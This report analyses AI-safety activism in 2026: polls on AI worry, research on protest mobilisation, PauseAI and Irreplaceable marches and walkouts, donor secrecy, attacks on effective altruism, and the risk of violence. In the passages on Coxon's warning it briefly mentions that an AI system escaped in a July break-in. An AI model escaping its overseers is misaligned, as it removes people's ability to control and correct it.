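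An experiment could test directly whether each additional constituent who contacts a legislator has more or less influence than the last. Suppose 200 state legislators were undecided about a bill on AI audits. Campaigners could randomly divide them into four groups of 50 and arrange for each legislator to hear from 0, 5, 20 or 80 worried constituents, depending on the group. Researchers could then compare how the groups voted. With only 50 legislators in each group, they could detect only large differences, of perhaps 25 to 30 percentage points, so they would need to repeat the experiment in several states.

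The results would give an estimate of how many activists are needed. If five constituents had nearly as much effect as 80, about 2,200 people spread evenly across the 435 districts of the House of Representatives would be enough to put that pressure on every member. If groups smaller than 80 had little effect, it would take about 35,000. Even the lower figure is about five times the middle estimate of 450 effective altruists worldwide who would campaign regularly on AI.

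## Whether public worry about AI becomes activism

A third of Americans see a high risk that AI will cause human extinction, yet the marches over AI in San Francisco and London in 2026 each drew between a few dozen and about a thousand people. Some gap is normal, since even the biggest protests rarely attract more than a few per cent of a population, but the gap for AI is much wider. One likely reason is that hardly anybody has asked the people who are worried to do anything.

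### Opinion in the autumn of 2026

ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,545 American adults on October 9–13, and 57% called AI bad for society while 42% called it good. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% of human extinction. Extinction ranked last of the five dangers in the poll, but a third of American adults is about 90 million people.

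Another October poll, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, showed similar unease. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Results like these depend a good deal on the wording. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, only 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Another 11% called the effect positive, and the remaining half were unsure or didn't answer. The ABC poll got a higher figure partly because almost nobody in it was undecided. A Politico poll from mid-September offered a scale of answers about extinction. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026)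 reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The share who are "worried about extinction" therefore ranges from 17% to 63%, depending on which answers count.

People who worry about AI may not share a movement's goals, either. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured pausing AI development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue unabated. In the Reuters poll, 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing. But very few Americans want to stop AI completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), because most also hope for medical discoveries and think the country has to develop AI faster than China. A campaign for a pause or a slowdown would therefore start with about half the public on its side, far more than a campaign to end AI development for good.

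### How little AI weighs in people's votes

The salience of AI, meaning how much it weighs with people when they vote or act, is much lower than worry about it. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), registered voters rated how important each of 16 issues was to their vote. AI came 11th, with 44% calling it very important, compared with 84% for the economy and 68% for healthcare. Voters could call as many issues very important as they liked, so 44% is probably an overestimate of AI's salience.

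Gallup asks people to name the country's most important problem without showing them a list. In September 2026, 1% mentioned the advance of computers and technology and 30% the government or poor leadership, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. The poll began a week before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so some answers may predate the autumn's alarm.

This is hard to reconcile with November's exit poll, unless the 56% who called AI and data centres a major factor were mostly thinking of data centres. Pew Research Center also found that 61% of voters disliked politicians who supported building data centres near them, while 8% liked such politicians. Even Republicans leaned against them by about three to one. People can see data centres, but they tend to expect AI's other harms to happen to someone else. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026)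 reported that 27% of workers worried about technology making their own job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier but far below the 65% of adults who see a high risk of many jobs disappearing.

Many people also have more pressing worries than AI. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that half the public is very concerned about AI's role in the economy, but nearly three quarters are very concerned about the price of food and of petrol.

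Some people who worry about AI see nothing useful they could do about it. About half of Americans trust neither party to handle AI, so voting isn't an obvious way to act on that worry. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota quoted in the Los Angeles Times, fears that self-driving trucks will take his job and brings up the *Terminator* films unprompted, but he thinks he can't do anything to control the technology.

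### Where sympathisers drop out

In *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers* (1987), the Dutch social scientists Klandermans and Oegema studied the gap between supporting a protest and attending it. They examined a demonstration in The Hague on October 29, 1983, against NATO's plan to station cruise missiles in the Netherlands. About 550,000 people came, nearly 4% of the Dutch population.

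The researchers identified four reasons people stay away. Some don't sympathise with the movement, and others sympathise but nobody has tried to recruit them. Others hear the appeal but aren't motivated to go, and some want to go but can't. The researchers surveyed people in one community to see how many the movement lost at each point.

| Step | Share of everyone surveyed | Share of the previous step |
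|---|---|---|
| Sympathised with the peace movement | about 74% | |
| Had also been the target of an appeal to attend | about 59% | 80% |
| Also wanted to go | about 10% | 17% |
| Went | about 4% | 40% |

Churches, trade unions and political parties backed the Dutch peace movement, so its appeal reached four in five sympathisers. But five in six of those it reached didn't want to go to the demonstration, and more than half of those who did want to go stayed at home. The last two shares are based on very few people because the survey was small, but the national turnout suggests that 4% is about right.

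This mobilisation was unusually large, passing the mark of 3.5% of the population that Chenoweth later made famous. The Dutch government still agreed in 1985 to take the missiles. They never arrived, because the 1987 treaty abolished that class of weapon.

Sympathisers have reasons to stay at home besides laziness or insincerity. Critical mass theory implies that one extra marcher among half a million has almost no reason to go, yet half a million people went. *Social movements and collective behavior*, a systematic review of psychological studies, reports that people's commitment to the shared goal and the reactions they expect from those close to them both predict whether they take part. Purely personal gains and losses, such as time, money or job opportunities, are weaker predictors.

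It therefore matters a great deal who asks. *The missing link in the diffusion of protest* (Walgrave and Wouters, 2014) explains that people often agree to a request from someone they know because they value the relationship and want to fit in. It also cites consumer research in which friends' recommendations influenced buyers much more than advertisements did.

### Freedom Summer

In his 1986 study of Freedom Summer, Doug McAdam found the same pattern among people who had already volunteered for something dangerous. The organisers recruited students, most of them white and from the North, to spend the summer of 1964 registering black voters in Mississippi. Of the applicants McAdam could trace, 720 went and 239 withdrew beforehand.

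Since both groups believed in the cause, McAdam looked for other differences. Applicants had listed on their forms the people who should be kept informed about their summer, so McAdam could work out who knew whom. Those who went had more than twice as many close ties to other participants as those who withdrew. They also belonged to more organisations and had done more civil rights work before.

Joining a Saturday march through London is far easier and safer than joining Freedom Summer in Mississippi, where three of the project's workers were murdered in its first days. Friends may matter less to whether people take part when doing so is easier and safer. But an AI safety movement also needs people who will keep coming back for years, and Freedom Summer may be the better comparison for that.

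The effective altruism community has the kind of close friendships that McAdam found important, so its members can probably fill a small demonstration by asking one another. They would struggle to fill a large one, because they mostly know people like themselves.

### Who marched in 2026

PauseAI and Stop AI are the best-known groups protesting against the development of superhuman AI. PauseAI began in 2023 and keeps its protests legal. Each of its local groups might have five active members or fifty, and there seems to be no public count of how many people are active in PauseAI each month. Stop AI is much smaller and wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Its members in the San Francisco area have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, usually a few at a time.

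Attendance at marches is the best available sign of growth, though reporters' estimates are rough. Four marches in 2026, not counting the student walkouts in October, give an idea of who will turn out.

| Month | Place | Organiser | Turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | London | PauseAI, with groups concerned about present-day harms | More than 300 | Heads of AI companies should publicly support a pause |
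| March | San Francisco | Michaël Trazzi, under the name Stop the AI Race | A few dozen to a couple of hundred | Each company should commit to pausing if all the others do |
| November | London | PauseAI UK | Hundreds, or about 1,000 by the highest estimate | A pause in developing advanced AI |
| December | London | Pull the Plug | Hundreds | Laws on AI that put people first |

The San Francisco marchers gathered outside Anthropic's office in a crowd that would have fitted into a couple of underground train carriages. According to Transformer, an AI-generated picture of the event instead showed a dense crowd and a woman with a megaphone in front of a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner. Many of the real signs would have meant little to a passer-by. On one, a marcher hoped that the companies' GPUs, the chips that run AI models, would "chip and shatter".

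PauseAI UK's march on November 21 was mainly about extinction, judging by the three people quoted in Yeni Şafak. Josh, 24, thought an AI smarter than all humans could endanger everyone on the planet. Alastair, 60, expected humanity to lose control and feared that it might die out. Chris, 33, admitted that he sounded like science fiction. He wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems, and stressed that this was separate from AI's threat to cybersecurity, which he also took seriously. Three people can't represent hundreds, and reporters look for vivid quotes, but all three were worried about extinction, which campaigners often assume ordinary people won't march over.

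The march on December 5 was different. Amnesty International, the Good Law Project and Black Lives Matter UK supported it, A News reported, and opponents of planned data centres came from as far away as Manchester, Devon and Cardiff. The marchers carried large puppets of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg from the BBC's headquarters towards Downing Street. Ioan Marc Jones, a spokesperson for Pull the Plug, asked for "people-led regulation" instead of rules shaped by the technology companies. He thought many people were scared of AI and didn't know what to do about it.

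In the spring, Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that conversations about extinction would never bring hundreds of people to a protest, but they apparently did in London in November. Two weeks later, a march with a much broader message and far better-known backers also drew hundreds, and nothing in the reports suggests it was larger. The comparison is imperfect, because some people may have gone to both and others may have felt that one march in a fortnight was enough. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a wider set of grievances automatically produces a bigger crowd.

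Growth is harder to judge. If 1,000 people came in November, attendance at PauseAI's London marches had more than tripled in nine months, but if "hundreds" meant 400, it had grown by about a third. Either way, PauseAI can't be credited with all of the growth, because the July break-in and Coxon's warning came between the two marches. If PauseAI grows only after frightening news, it may shrink again when there is less such news.

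### How many marchers were effective altruists

Nobody seems to have measured what share of the marchers were effective altruists, but estimates of the community's size put some limits on it. If a fifth of the world's 8,000 or so committed effective altruists live in Britain, and 35% of those 1,600 people put AI first, that makes 560. If one in five of them had marched in November, they would have been about 110 people, or 11% of a crowd of 1,000. If half had marched, they would have made up 28% of a crowd that size but most of a crowd of 400. So effective altruists were probably a minority in November. In San Francisco, where the crowd was smaller and the community is strong, they could easily have been a majority.

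A survey on the day would give a much better answer, and researchers have done such surveys since the 1960s. Interviewers typically walk through the crowd, choose every tenth or twentieth person, and either ask questions on the spot or hand over a questionnaire to post back. *Selection and response bias* (Walgrave and Verhulst, 2011) lists the results of many earlier surveys. At an antinuclear march in London in 1965, 81% of the people who received a questionnaire returned it, while at one in Washington in 1979 only 42% did. Low response would be a particular problem here because effective altruists are the sort of people who fill in surveys, so they could be overrepresented among the replies. Asking everyone selected a few questions face to face would show whether those who replied by post were typical.

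About 300 replies would be enough to measure a share of 25% to within five percentage points. Surveying one march would not be enough, however. Van Stekelenburg et al. (2012), in *Contextualizing contestation*, expect people's motives to vary with the issue and circumstances of each demonstration, and they propose comparing several. The London marches of November and December would have suited such a comparison well. Researchers could have asked people at both whether they considered themselves effective altruists, who had invited them, and whether they would join a march about the other group's main concern.

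### The case for leading with present harms

If people mostly join because a friend asks, the friend still needs a message. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work mainly for organisations that communicate with the public about AI and other technologies, think campaigners should start by talking about jobs and children. They tested this in October 2025 by asking 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

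They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and the least compelling in each set. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly. In its simplest form, a message's score is

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

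A message that people picked as best in 40% of its appearances and worst in 15% would score 0.25. If everyone chose at random, every message would score about zero.

Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. The three messages about children scored about equally well, so campaigners can word their appeals on that theme fairly freely. Existential risk did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth out of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, also a severe risk, appealed mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

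Trippenbach and colleagues support this with a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, in which 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. They also found that hardly anyone searched the internet for "AI extinction", even after famous scientists signed warnings about it. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they jumped after news reports linking suicides to chatbots. The researchers think most people see AI as one part of a larger system that is making their lives less secure, and that campaigners can work with that feeling.

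Together with the Social Change Lab trial, in which extinction also came last, this is decent evidence about what the average person responds to, but weaker evidence about what recruits activists. Maximum difference scores are relative, so one of the six themes has to come last even if all of them would work well, or none would. Participants were also only predicting what they would do. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but seldom connected the danger with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The message about jobs did best, but even people who find it the most compelling may respond by retraining rather than by campaigning.

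Averages can also mislead a movement that needs only a small share of the public. A message that most people dislike could persuade one in 1,000 to join a local group, while one that most people like persuades only one in 10,000. The disliked message would score lower in a test like this but recruit ten times as many activists. The article by Yudkowsky that drew John Sherman into the cause predicted that everyone on Earth would die.

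### Evidence that extinction warnings persuade

The best contrary evidence is Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Reading about catastrophic risks from AI made people more concerned about those risks and no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against the fear that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns. It doesn't directly contradict Trippenbach and colleagues, because people in these experiments also already cared more about present harms than catastrophic ones, and being more concerned isn't the same as taking action.

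Insiders' warnings about extinction were all over the news in September 2026, which provided a rough test of whether such warnings change public opinion. The Straits Times reported that 69% of respondents in the Reuters poll had followed the story of AI companies calling for a slowdown. The share who thought AI was harming society rose from 36% in August to 39%, too small a change to distinguish from chance in a poll of 1,277 people. The warnings reached most of the country, but there is little sign that they changed many minds within a couple of weeks.

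Coxon's warning may still have produced more activists than the three-point change suggests, if it turned mild concern into strong concern among people who were already worried. It also had advantages over the messages in the 2025 test, because it came from an insider who had given up a job to speak and who could point to a real break-in. The argument that people can't relate to an escaped AI system is also weaker now that one has escaped.

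The two approaches might also suit different people. Trippenbach and colleagues divided their five-country sample into 20 groups and looked for those who worry about AI and tend to take civic action. One group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", would number about 20 million across the five countries. They are well educated, use AI a lot, follow the news and protest much more often than their neighbours. If one in 1,000 of them campaigned regularly on AI, there would be 20,000 such campaigners, compared with a middle estimate of 450 among all the world's effective altruists.

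### The Dutch figures applied to AI

The table gives a rough estimate, based on the Dutch study, of how many Americans might march against extinction. The middle column applies the Dutch shares to the 33% of adults who see a high risk of extinction. The last column does the same, but assumes that an appeal reaches only 1% of them instead of 80%.

| Step | Dutch shares throughout | Only 1% reached |
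|---|---|---|
| See a high risk of extinction | 89 million | 89 million |
| Receive an appeal to march | 71 million | 890,000 |
| Want to go | 12 million | 150,000 |
| Go | 4.8 million | 60,000 |

A crowd of 4.8 million would be nearly 2% of American adults and would approach the size of the "No Kings" protests of 2025. Even 60,000 people would be more than 100 times the number of effective altruists likely to campaign regularly. If the calculation were roughly right, the size of the effective altruism community would hardly matter, except in determining who organised the protests.

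The San Francisco march suggests that it is far from right. The Bay Area has roughly 6 million adults. If a third of them feared extinction and had responded as the Dutch did, about 100,000 would have joined the march in March, or about 1,300 if only 1% had received an appeal. At most a couple of hundred came. Opinion may have been milder before the summer's break-in, but that can't explain a shortfall of this size.

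The starting figure is the part most likely to be wrong. Dutch sympathisers supported a movement, many of them for years, whereas someone who tells a pollster that AI carries a high risk of extinction may never have heard of PauseAI, may dislike its demand for a pause, or may have answered without much thought. A person who truly expected to die because of AI would surely rank it above the economy as a voting issue, and most people who report a high risk evidently don't. The Dutch also had a definite decision to oppose, on a known number of missiles, which their government could still refuse. AI campaigners seldom have such a clear target. Almost anyone in the Netherlands can also travel to The Hague and back in a day, while most Americans live too far from San Francisco to do the same.

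The other shares may not carry over either. As a movement grows, it reaches people who care less, so the share who want to march should fall. But it could also rise, because people are more willing to join a march when their friends are going. The calculation also covers only a single march, and nobody knows what fraction of first-time marchers come back.

Organisers could find out much of this at their next large march. They could buy advertisements aimed at 200,000 people nearby, and randomly show half of them a message about extinction and the other half a message about jobs. Each advertisement would carry its own sign-up code, which volunteers would scan on the day. If one message brought 1 person in 1,000 and the other brought 1.5, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. The organisers would then need to check who was still active six months later, and what those people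 wanted from the government.

A second test might matter more. Organisers could take a few thousand people who had signed a petition on AI but never attended an event, email half of them a standard invitation, and have local volunteers phone the other half and offer to travel with them. If the calls led to two or three times the attendance of the emails, whatever the volunteers talked about, campaigners would do better to train people to make them than to keep arguing about whether to emphasise extinction or job losses.

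## What happens when effective altruists help organise a wider movement

Effective altruists can support a wider movement by paying organisers or helping to start groups whose members mostly come from outside effective altruism. The main American example is Irreplaceable, a campaign that launched on August 28, 2026 and sponsored student walkouts across the country less than eight weeks later. The walkouts drew students worried about surveillance, cheating and university contracts. They also made it easy for opponents to claim that a small network was manufacturing the protests.

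### How Irreplaceable began

Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that veterans of two climate groups, the Sunrise Movement and 350.org, started the campaign. Protos, which covers cryptocurrency, is hostile to Irreplaceable, but its claims are specific. Jeremy Ornstein, a strategist at Irreplaceable, also works for the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that briefly employed John Sherman. The day before the launch, the founder of an AI safety fellowship told the effective altruism community that Irreplaceable had come out of the Center. Protos describes the Center as funded by effective altruists. This evidence doesn't establish how much say the Center has in the campaign now.

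Irreplaceable hasn't named its donors. Its website mentions an Education Fund and an Action Fund, and takes donations through ActBlue, the platform that most Democratic campaigns use. It had enough money to offer organisers $2,000 a week to look after about a dozen large campuses each, find political partners and run a programme for online creators. Covering its target of 100 colleges would take about nine organisers and cost $18,000 a week.

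Irreplaceable has three demands. "A say" means that the public decides how and where companies use AI, and "a stake" means an economy that works for everyone. "A slowdown" means preventing AI systems that pose existential risks to humans and the planet. Only the slowdown comes from AI safety's traditional concerns. Most of the group's home page is about jobs, children, electricity bills and rich executives, although the group also accuses those executives of building a "doomsday machine".

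Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* is a timetable for winning a federal law. In 2026 the group wants to turn anger over data centres, bills and layoffs into a base of millions of supporters. In 2027 it will bring together unions, parents, faith leaders and climate organisations to agree on a shared agenda, and in 2028 it will ask every politician to endorse all three demands. It hopes for a law in the next president's first hundred days and binding rules by January 1, 2030. This timetable is slow for anyone who expects dangerous systems before 2030. The plan also lets a large coalition settle the agenda in 2027, when most of its members will have joined for reasons other than the risk of extinction.

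### The walkouts of October 20

On the day of the protests, the Tallahassee television station WTXL reported that organisers expected more than 50 locations to take part. Protests took place in more than 50 cities, according to UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, which summarises a France 24 report. The Italian site TGCOM24 reported thousands of students in 31 states but gave no source for the figure (*Prima "compagno di studi", oggi nemico*).

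There seems to be no reliable national count. Fifty places would have drawn 2,000 people in total at 40 each, or 10,000 at 200 each, so "thousands" is believable. That would still be modest for a student protest. Sunrise Movement's *100,000+ Students to Walk Out Alongside Workers in Largest One-Day Strike* (2026) claimed more than 100,000 for May Day, though that was the organisers' own figure, published that morning.

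The Boston organisers stayed closest to the national message. They expected students from seven universities, including MIT and Harvard, and the local Massachusetts AI Action Network sponsored the event with Irreplaceable (Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026)). David Green, one of the organisers, called for a freeze on AI development until safety measures and public oversight were in place (Boston 25 News, 2026). The president of the state teachers' association, who also spoke, wanted "educators, not ed-tech".

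At Florida A&M University, students organising with the activist group Dream Defenders talked mainly about AI surveillance. One of them, Adriana Clanton, also complained to WTXL about hiring software that rejects applicants before a recruiter sees them.

A few dozen students marched at San Diego State University, according to KPBS's *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*. California State University had renewed that contract for three years, at $39 million, after its campuses had cut jobs to save money. The marchers also carried signs opposing data centres and the use of AI by immigration officers and the Israeli military. KPBS didn't mention Irreplaceable, so the march may have been organised separately and just happened on the same date.

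Genevieve Morrison, who organised the walkout at the Colorado School of Mines, talked about classmates cheating with AI, harm to the climate, and programmers graduating into a job market where they are no longer in demand. John Henry Williams organised the Denver rally outside the state's utilities regulator and demanded a statewide moratorium with rules for data centres (Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*).

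The message sometimes changed before a protest began. Fox 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* drew on information from Irreplaceable and mentioned its demand for safeguards against catastrophic risks, but the headline and first sentence were about freezing data centres.

### Whether the coalition has drifted

Leicht predicted that popular causes would take over a movement like this one. People can march together for different reasons and still want the same law, so the variety of complaints on October 20 doesn't prove him right. The movement would have drifted if its money, votes and bargaining power stopped serving its original aim. For example, Irreplaceable might endorse candidates who promised a say and a stake but no slowdown, or back a federal bill that compensated workers and protected children but left companies free to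 build whatever they liked. There is no sign of either so far, but the group is only three months old and has not had to negotiate a bill.

The walkouts are mildly encouraging, since students in several states all asked for a freeze despite having very different worries. But they defined it loosely. In the version Fox 5 DC reported, the freeze would last until the public had a voice in how companies develop and use AI. A government could hold a public consultation, declare the condition met and let companies train a more dangerous model the next day. And a moratorium in Colorado wouldn't stop anyone from training a model in Texas. The movement could therefore keep calling for a freeze while drifting far from the goal of preventing catastrophe.

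It is also unclear whose aims the campaign should be judged against. Irreplaceable's founders came from climate campaigns and may care about all three demands equally. If they gave up the slowdown to win the other two, they might see that as an ordinary compromise, while a donor who funded the campaign because of extinction risk would call it drift.

Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* gives several reasons to doubt that AI's critics will stay united. Some of them regard talk of extinction as industry hype. People who stop a data centre in their own neighbourhood may lose interest once they have won. Local campaigns often attack data centres for using too much water, but some AI safety advocates, and Understanding AI itself, consider this complaint greatly exaggerated. Effective altruists who care about evidence would have to correct their allies or keep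 quiet. Irreplaceable's home page and plan avoid this problem by mentioning electricity bills instead of water.

Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that jobs and children are what people are feeling now, which "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. A bill that Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March supports his point. It would ban the construction of data centres until Congress passed a comprehensive law on AI, using a popular local grievance as leverage for wider rules. Whether those rules covered loss of control would depend on who was still paying attention when Congress wrote them.

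### Who pays for public campaigns

Irreplaceable is one of several public campaigns that have money or staff from AI safety organisations. The Center for AI Safety announced in October that it was supporting Team Human, a group of online creators with more than 300 million subscribers in total, presumably counting many people more than once. The creators asked their audiences to sign a statement calling for a global slowdown through international agreements, a much narrower demand than Irreplaceable's.

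The Center also co-sponsored a songwriting contest about life with AI. The first prize of $15,000 went to a folk song about the creative and environmental losses when machines make art. A song about building something we can no longer control came third and won $3,000. One contest proves little, but most of the prize money went to songs about subjects other than catastrophic risk, even though the Center is devoted to it.

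Much larger sums have gone into elections. Public First Action, the nonprofit arm of the network that backs candidates who favour stricter AI rules, can keep its donors secret. When Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* examined the group's accounts, its only publicly known donation was $20 million from Anthropic, given on the condition that it not be used to influence federal elections. The group had still passed $5.5 million to its election committees, so at least that much must have come from anonymous donors.

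Six people gave to the committees openly, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, and others whom Transformer links to effective altruism and the Bay Area's AI safety community. The largest named donor, the Berkeley researcher Michael Cohen, gave $500,000 and said the secrecy "seems pretty standard". Such secrecy is common, and industry groups also hide their donors, but it is awkward for Public First Action, which lists accountability and transparency as its main policy issue.

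More money is probably coming. Leicht wrote in *The Flood* in July that many AI company employees who care about safety were about to become very rich as their companies went public. He warned that donations visibly concentrated in a handful of organisations would make people suspicious and provoke opponents to fight harder. He wanted the money spread across many groups that could speak to candidates in both parties. This would also make it harder to blame all the groups for one campaign's mistakes.

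### The attacks of autumn 2026

Critics attacked effective altruism by name after warnings from AI company insiders became front-page news. AFP reported that a White House memo accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families" (some effective altruists support work to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp), the New York Post called it a "wacky cult", and the Daily Caller, a conservative site, wrote of an "AI Doomsday Cartel". The venture capitalist David Sacks claimed that organizations tied to effective altruism formed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" lobbying for tougher rules.

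The more serious charge is that effective altruists manufacture what looks like public concern. Some of the links on which this charge is based are documented.

| Charge | On record | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| The Center for AI Safety runs Irreplaceable | They share a strategist, and a fellowship founder said the campaign came out of the Center | That the Center pays for it or gives it orders |
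| The student protests are fake | Irreplaceable offered pay to organisers and hasn't named its donors | That the students didn't mean what they said |
| Effective altruists planned the summer's slowdown campaign | Some of the people involved share funders, past employers and friends | That anyone planned the events in advance |
| Effective altruists secretly fund election campaigns | Several named donors have ties to the community | That the anonymous donors do too |

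The Stanford Review made the most detailed case that the employees' letter on pacing was planned in advance. It traced the two nonprofits that supported the letter, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, to effective altruism. Guidelight's Page Hedley, for instance, has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015 and used to be a director at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. Encode's disclosed supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute.

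Connections like these are weak evidence of a plot because they are common in AI safety. By the earlier estimate, effective altruists make up between a quarter and two thirds of the field. Among five people picked at random from the field, the chance that at least one is an effective altruist is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, at the lower figure and more than 99% at the higher one. The Stanford Review would therefore have found plenty of ties whether or not anyone had coordinated. Messages from before July about how to exploit an accident, for example, would be evidence of planning.

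Critics have a better case against Irreplaceable, but only about its secrecy. Astroturfing usually means disguising a sponsored campaign as a spontaneous one. Irreplaceable let the local press name it as the sponsor of the walkouts, and paying organisers is normal for unions and most other large movements. However, it calls itself "people-powered" while hiding who funds it. It could answer most of the criticism by naming its donors.

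There is good evidence that students were angry about AI without any help from Irreplaceable. Eighteen days before it launched, more than 30 students protested at OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington after a training session run by Sunrise and two other groups. Police arrested 13 people, according to Common Dreams' *Stop Stealing Our Future* (2026). In November nearly 200 students walked out of an arts school in New Haven, several times as many as had marched in San Diego. Two students organised the walkout after the school used AI to make a poster celebrating one of them (WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026)).

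Leaders of effective altruism have mostly responded by trying to explain the movement. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that the community's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to honestly misunderstand them, and that it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, was glad that the movement has no leader or spokesperson, though he admitted that this sometimes leaves its story untold. These are reasonable answers to the accusation that effective altruism is a cult, but they don't address anonymous funding. Devin Kim, president of the Center for AI Safety, defended its campaigns as a way to give people a voice in a technology that has had no real democratic input.

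### Whether the label changes minds

No published experiment seems to have tested whether the words "effective altruism" make people less willing to support AI rules. The label can't have meant much to most voters before the autumn, because only 1–2% of American adults could explain it in 2025. Public opinion moved towards AI safety during the controversy. David Shor, a Democratic pollster quoted by Zvi, found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, although it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. He also found that large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after hearing about the risk from China. Zvi, who sympathises with AI safety, thought the attacks were having less and less effect. Support might still have grown faster without the attacks.

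Politicians and their staff know the label much better. A former Biden official said that people on the left in Washington think effective altruists are "the devil", while Silicon Valley sees them as nearly as left-wing as Senator Elizabeth Warren. Akshyae Singh told Transformer that people elsewhere mostly ask who effective altruists are. The label is therefore likely to do more harm in a private meeting with an official than in a conversation with a student about joining a walkout. That is one advantage of a wider movement, provided its organisers are open about their links to effective altruism. A student who joined a seemingly independent campaign and later read about its backers in the press might well feel used.

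Researchers could test this cheaply by showing people a short news story about a walkout and varying one sentence about who paid for it. Some people would read that the donors had ties to effective altruism, some would read that the donors were anonymous, and the rest would read nothing about money. With 1,500 people reading each version, the study could reliably detect a difference of about five percentage points in support. If anonymous donors put people off more than effective altruist ones did, Irreplaceable's secrecy would be hurting its cause.

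### The risk of violence

An open movement can't vet everyone who joins its conversations. After the Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's house in April 2026, police arrested the suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He was reportedly carrying a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years, Transformer reported, under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

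He posted one or two messages a month on a public server, which doesn't make him an organiser or show that PauseAI encouraged him. PauseAI condemned the attack and called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for". Within 48 hours, police had arrested two other people over shots fired at the same house and released them pending investigation. Those two reportedly had no connection with him.

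People in AI safety quickly condemned the attack, but many Reddit and Instagram users cheered, and one asked where to contribute to a bail fund. A movement that recruits among people who hate billionaires will attract some who approve of such attacks. But keeping the movement small wouldn't remove the danger, because the suspect had written about extinction, which is the narrow community's concern, rather than about his job or a data centre.

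Research on how radical acts affect moderate groups gives mixed results. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two experiments with 2,772 people for *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). Participants who read about activists using extreme tactics, such as destroying property, became more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement, which seemed reasonable by comparison. After the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway around London in 2022, researchers at Social Change Lab found that people who became more aware of the group also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much milder organisation.

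In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied how the violent protests that followed Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968 affected that year's presidential election. Like the study of the Tea Party, his used rainfall to isolate the protests' effect. He estimated that the violence moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide the election. A moderate group may therefore look better next to a violent one while the cause they share loses votes.

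As Leicht pointed out, moderates benefit only if the public can tell them from the radicals. PauseAI forbids direct action. Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI but wanted to use civil resistance, so they founded Stop AI (Morgan, 2026, *Inside the AI resistance*). Reichstadter's best-known protest was a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices, which endangered nobody but himself. Being separate from Stop AI protects PauseAI, but a broad coalition with hundreds of loosely connected local events has no such boundary. Irreplaceable has promised that members of Congress who side with the AI companies will face "hundreds of angry people at every town hall". Such protest is legal and often effective, but it needs trained stewards and firm rules about conduct.

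### Lasting without the founders' money

Some groups that protest about AI could carry on if every AI safety donor disappeared. Yale's clerical, technical and research workers belong to unions that have their own officers and can threaten to strike. In October they held what was reportedly their largest rally since 1983, partly to demand limits on AI tools at work (Connecticut Public's *Yale workers demand fair contract, and reins on AI* (2026)). They accuse Yale of introducing one such tool without the 90 days' notice their agreement requires.

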